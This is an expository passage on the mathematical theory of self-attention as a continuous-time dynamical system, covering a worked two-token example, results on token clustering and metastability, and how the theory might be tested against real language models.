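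$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(\sum_jP_{ij}\,V x_j\Big)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, $V$ combines the value and output matrices, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}$ removes the part of the force that would change the length of $x_i$. Time $t$ replaces the layer number, as if the network had infinitely many layers that each made a very small change.

Suppose there are two tokens on a circle, they give each other and themselves equal attention, and $V$ leaves every vector unchanged. The angle $\delta$ between them then follows

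$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=-\sin\delta$$

If the two tokens start 90 degrees apart, the angle between them falls to about 40 degrees at time 1 and 15 degrees at time 2, and they eventually meet. If $V$ reverses every vector instead, they move apart, and the angle reaches about 140 degrees at time 1. So unlike the equation fitted to GPT-2, this theory predicts the path of every token in a single input. It also predicts the effect of an intervention, because moving one token changes the force on the others.

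The main mathematical results concern what happens after a long time. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) shows that when $V$ leaves vectors unchanged, tokens gather towards the corners of a shape with flat sides. The result is for a model with one attention head, no MLPs, no layer normalisation, and the same weights at every layer. Some real models share weights between layers, but most don't.

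If all the tokens in a language model gathered at one point, the model would have to make the same prediction at every position. A useful model must therefore stop before this happens or have other parts that prevent it. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024) prove in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* that a very large number of tokens, starting almost evenly spread over the sphere, can stay close to an intermediate arrangement for a long time. Such an arrangement is a more plausible description of a network with a few dozen layers than the final collapse. But it is also a serious possibility that the MLPs, which the theory leaves out, prevent the collapse by separating tokens that attention brings together.

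Pandey and colleagues measured convergence between different prompts, but the theory concerns tokens within the same prompt, so their result doesn't test it. A direct test would put a trained model's value matrices into the equation, predict how the tokens in one text move, and compare the prediction with the recorded states. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) extends the mathematics to causal attention, where only earlier tokens influence a given token, as in language models. It leaves the analysis of real value matrices to future work.
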